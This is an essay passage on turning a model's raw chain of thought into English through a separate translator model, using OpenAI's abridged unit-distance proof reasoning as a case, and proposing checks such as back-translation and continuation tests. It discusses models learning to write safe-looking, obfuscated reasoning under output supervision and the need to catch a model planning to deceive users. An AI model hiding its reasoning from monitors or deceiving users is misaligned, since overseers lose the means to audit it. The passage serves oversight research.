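Kirchner and colleagues propose leaving a model's reasoning text as it is and having a second model turn it into an explanation. This avoids the legibility tax, the accuracy lost when a model is trained to write legibly, because the first model's text doesn't have to be readable. It should also reduce the pressure on the first model to hide things in its reasoning.

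Using one model both to reason and to translate its reasoning would be riskier than using a separate translator. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training only a model's outputs can still change its reasoning. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may also start to write safe-looking reasoning. Because the output follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe output more likely, so training reinforces it. A separate translator avoids both problems only if none of the first model's reward depends on the translation.

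The published reasoning behind the unit-distance proof is a translation of this general kind. OpenAI calls it an "abridged version" of the chain of thought, and it is the expert-edited summary that Bubeck cited to Quanta Magazine. The proof was edited in a similar way. Alon and colleagues explain that the model generated the mathematics in one go, and that people then used Codex, another OpenAI model, to improve the exposition.

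This limits what anyone can learn about how the model found the proof, but it doesn't cast doubt on the result, because mathematicians have checked the proof itself. The argument relies on infinite towers of number systems, and the model used one kind of tower where a slightly simpler kind would have worked. The mathematicians didn't know why, and their only clue was a line in the chain of thought about possible "nuisances" with the simpler kind. If they were reading the abridged text, that word might be the model's own or an editor's paraphrase, and heavier editing might have removed the line altogether. The mathematicians' own version of the proof is better mathematics, but it uses the simpler towers, so it would be a false record of what the model did.

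Gowers looks in the chain of thought for signs that the model searches for ideas much less efficiently than people do. He sees no obvious ones, but acknowledges that a lot of "actual thought" might lie behind each visible step. An abridged text is poor evidence of how efficiently the model searches, because editors cut dead ends first.

A good explanation of a model's reasoning can differ from an accurate translation of it. Someone who wants to know whether a proof is right needs the explanation, but checking whether a model planned to deceive a user requires the translation, including the parts that make the model look confused or dishonest.

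### Telling a translation from an invention

A capable translator can always produce sensible English, and it may know enough mathematics to supply the reasoning itself. Several checks could show whether it has done so, but each has a weakness.

**Back-translation** tests whether the English preserves what was distinctive about the original. Reproducing the original word for word is too strict a test, since a good translation leaves out verbal tics. A fairer test would be to show a second system the translation and two original passages from the same problem, and ask which passage was translated. If the system does no better than chance, the translation is probably a generic account of the problem. But success doesn't prove the translation is right, particularly if the two systems were trained together, as Denamganaï's proof about verbalisers shows.

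Independent translators should agree about what a passage means. But they may agree because they read the same surrounding text, so they should also be tested on a version with the odd words blanked out. If two translators agree on 80% of passages with the odd words and 78% without them, the words contributed almost nothing to the agreement. Models from different companies also learned from much of the same human writing, so they may agree because they share expectations about what a model would be thinking.

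In the **continuation** check, the original model carries on from the translation instead of its own text. Anwar and colleagues provide a reason to favour this check, because a model that predicts its own outputs has no information gap. The model only has to use its odd words, not explain them. When nostalgebraist asked o3 to explain its odd words, it failed.

Checking whether a model still gets the right answer when given a translation of its reasoning is too weak a test of the translation's accuracy. A translator that wrote good hints instead of translating the reasoning might help the model succeed just as often as an accurate translator would. Gowers describes how a few short hints could lead an expert through most of the unit-distance argument. The first two are to look for a counterexample and to generalise the best known construction.

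Chains that contain a mistake make a better test. Suppose a model makes a mistake halfway through a problem and reaches the same wrong answer in 80% of continuations from its own text. If it continues from an accurate translation instead, it should still reach that answer about 80% of the time. If the figure drops to 30%, the translator has been correcting the reasoning. Researchers should also hide the question and the rest of the chain from the translator, much as Lanham and colleagues did with their paraphraser. Translating into English could change how well the model reasons even if the meaning survives, so a small difference would be only weak evidence of an inaccurate translation.

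OpenAI could run this check on its unit-distance summary. It has already rerun its models on the problem with different amounts of computation, so it knows roughly how often they succeed unaided. It could restart the original model from matching points in the raw text and the summary, including points where the model was following an idea that failed, and see whether it continues the same way from both.

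A developer can train a new model to write clearly even after an old model is gone, but continuation tests on the old model's reasoning require that model. If o3's weights are lost, people may still find a convincing translation of its transcripts, but they won't be able to find out whether o3 could have used the translation.
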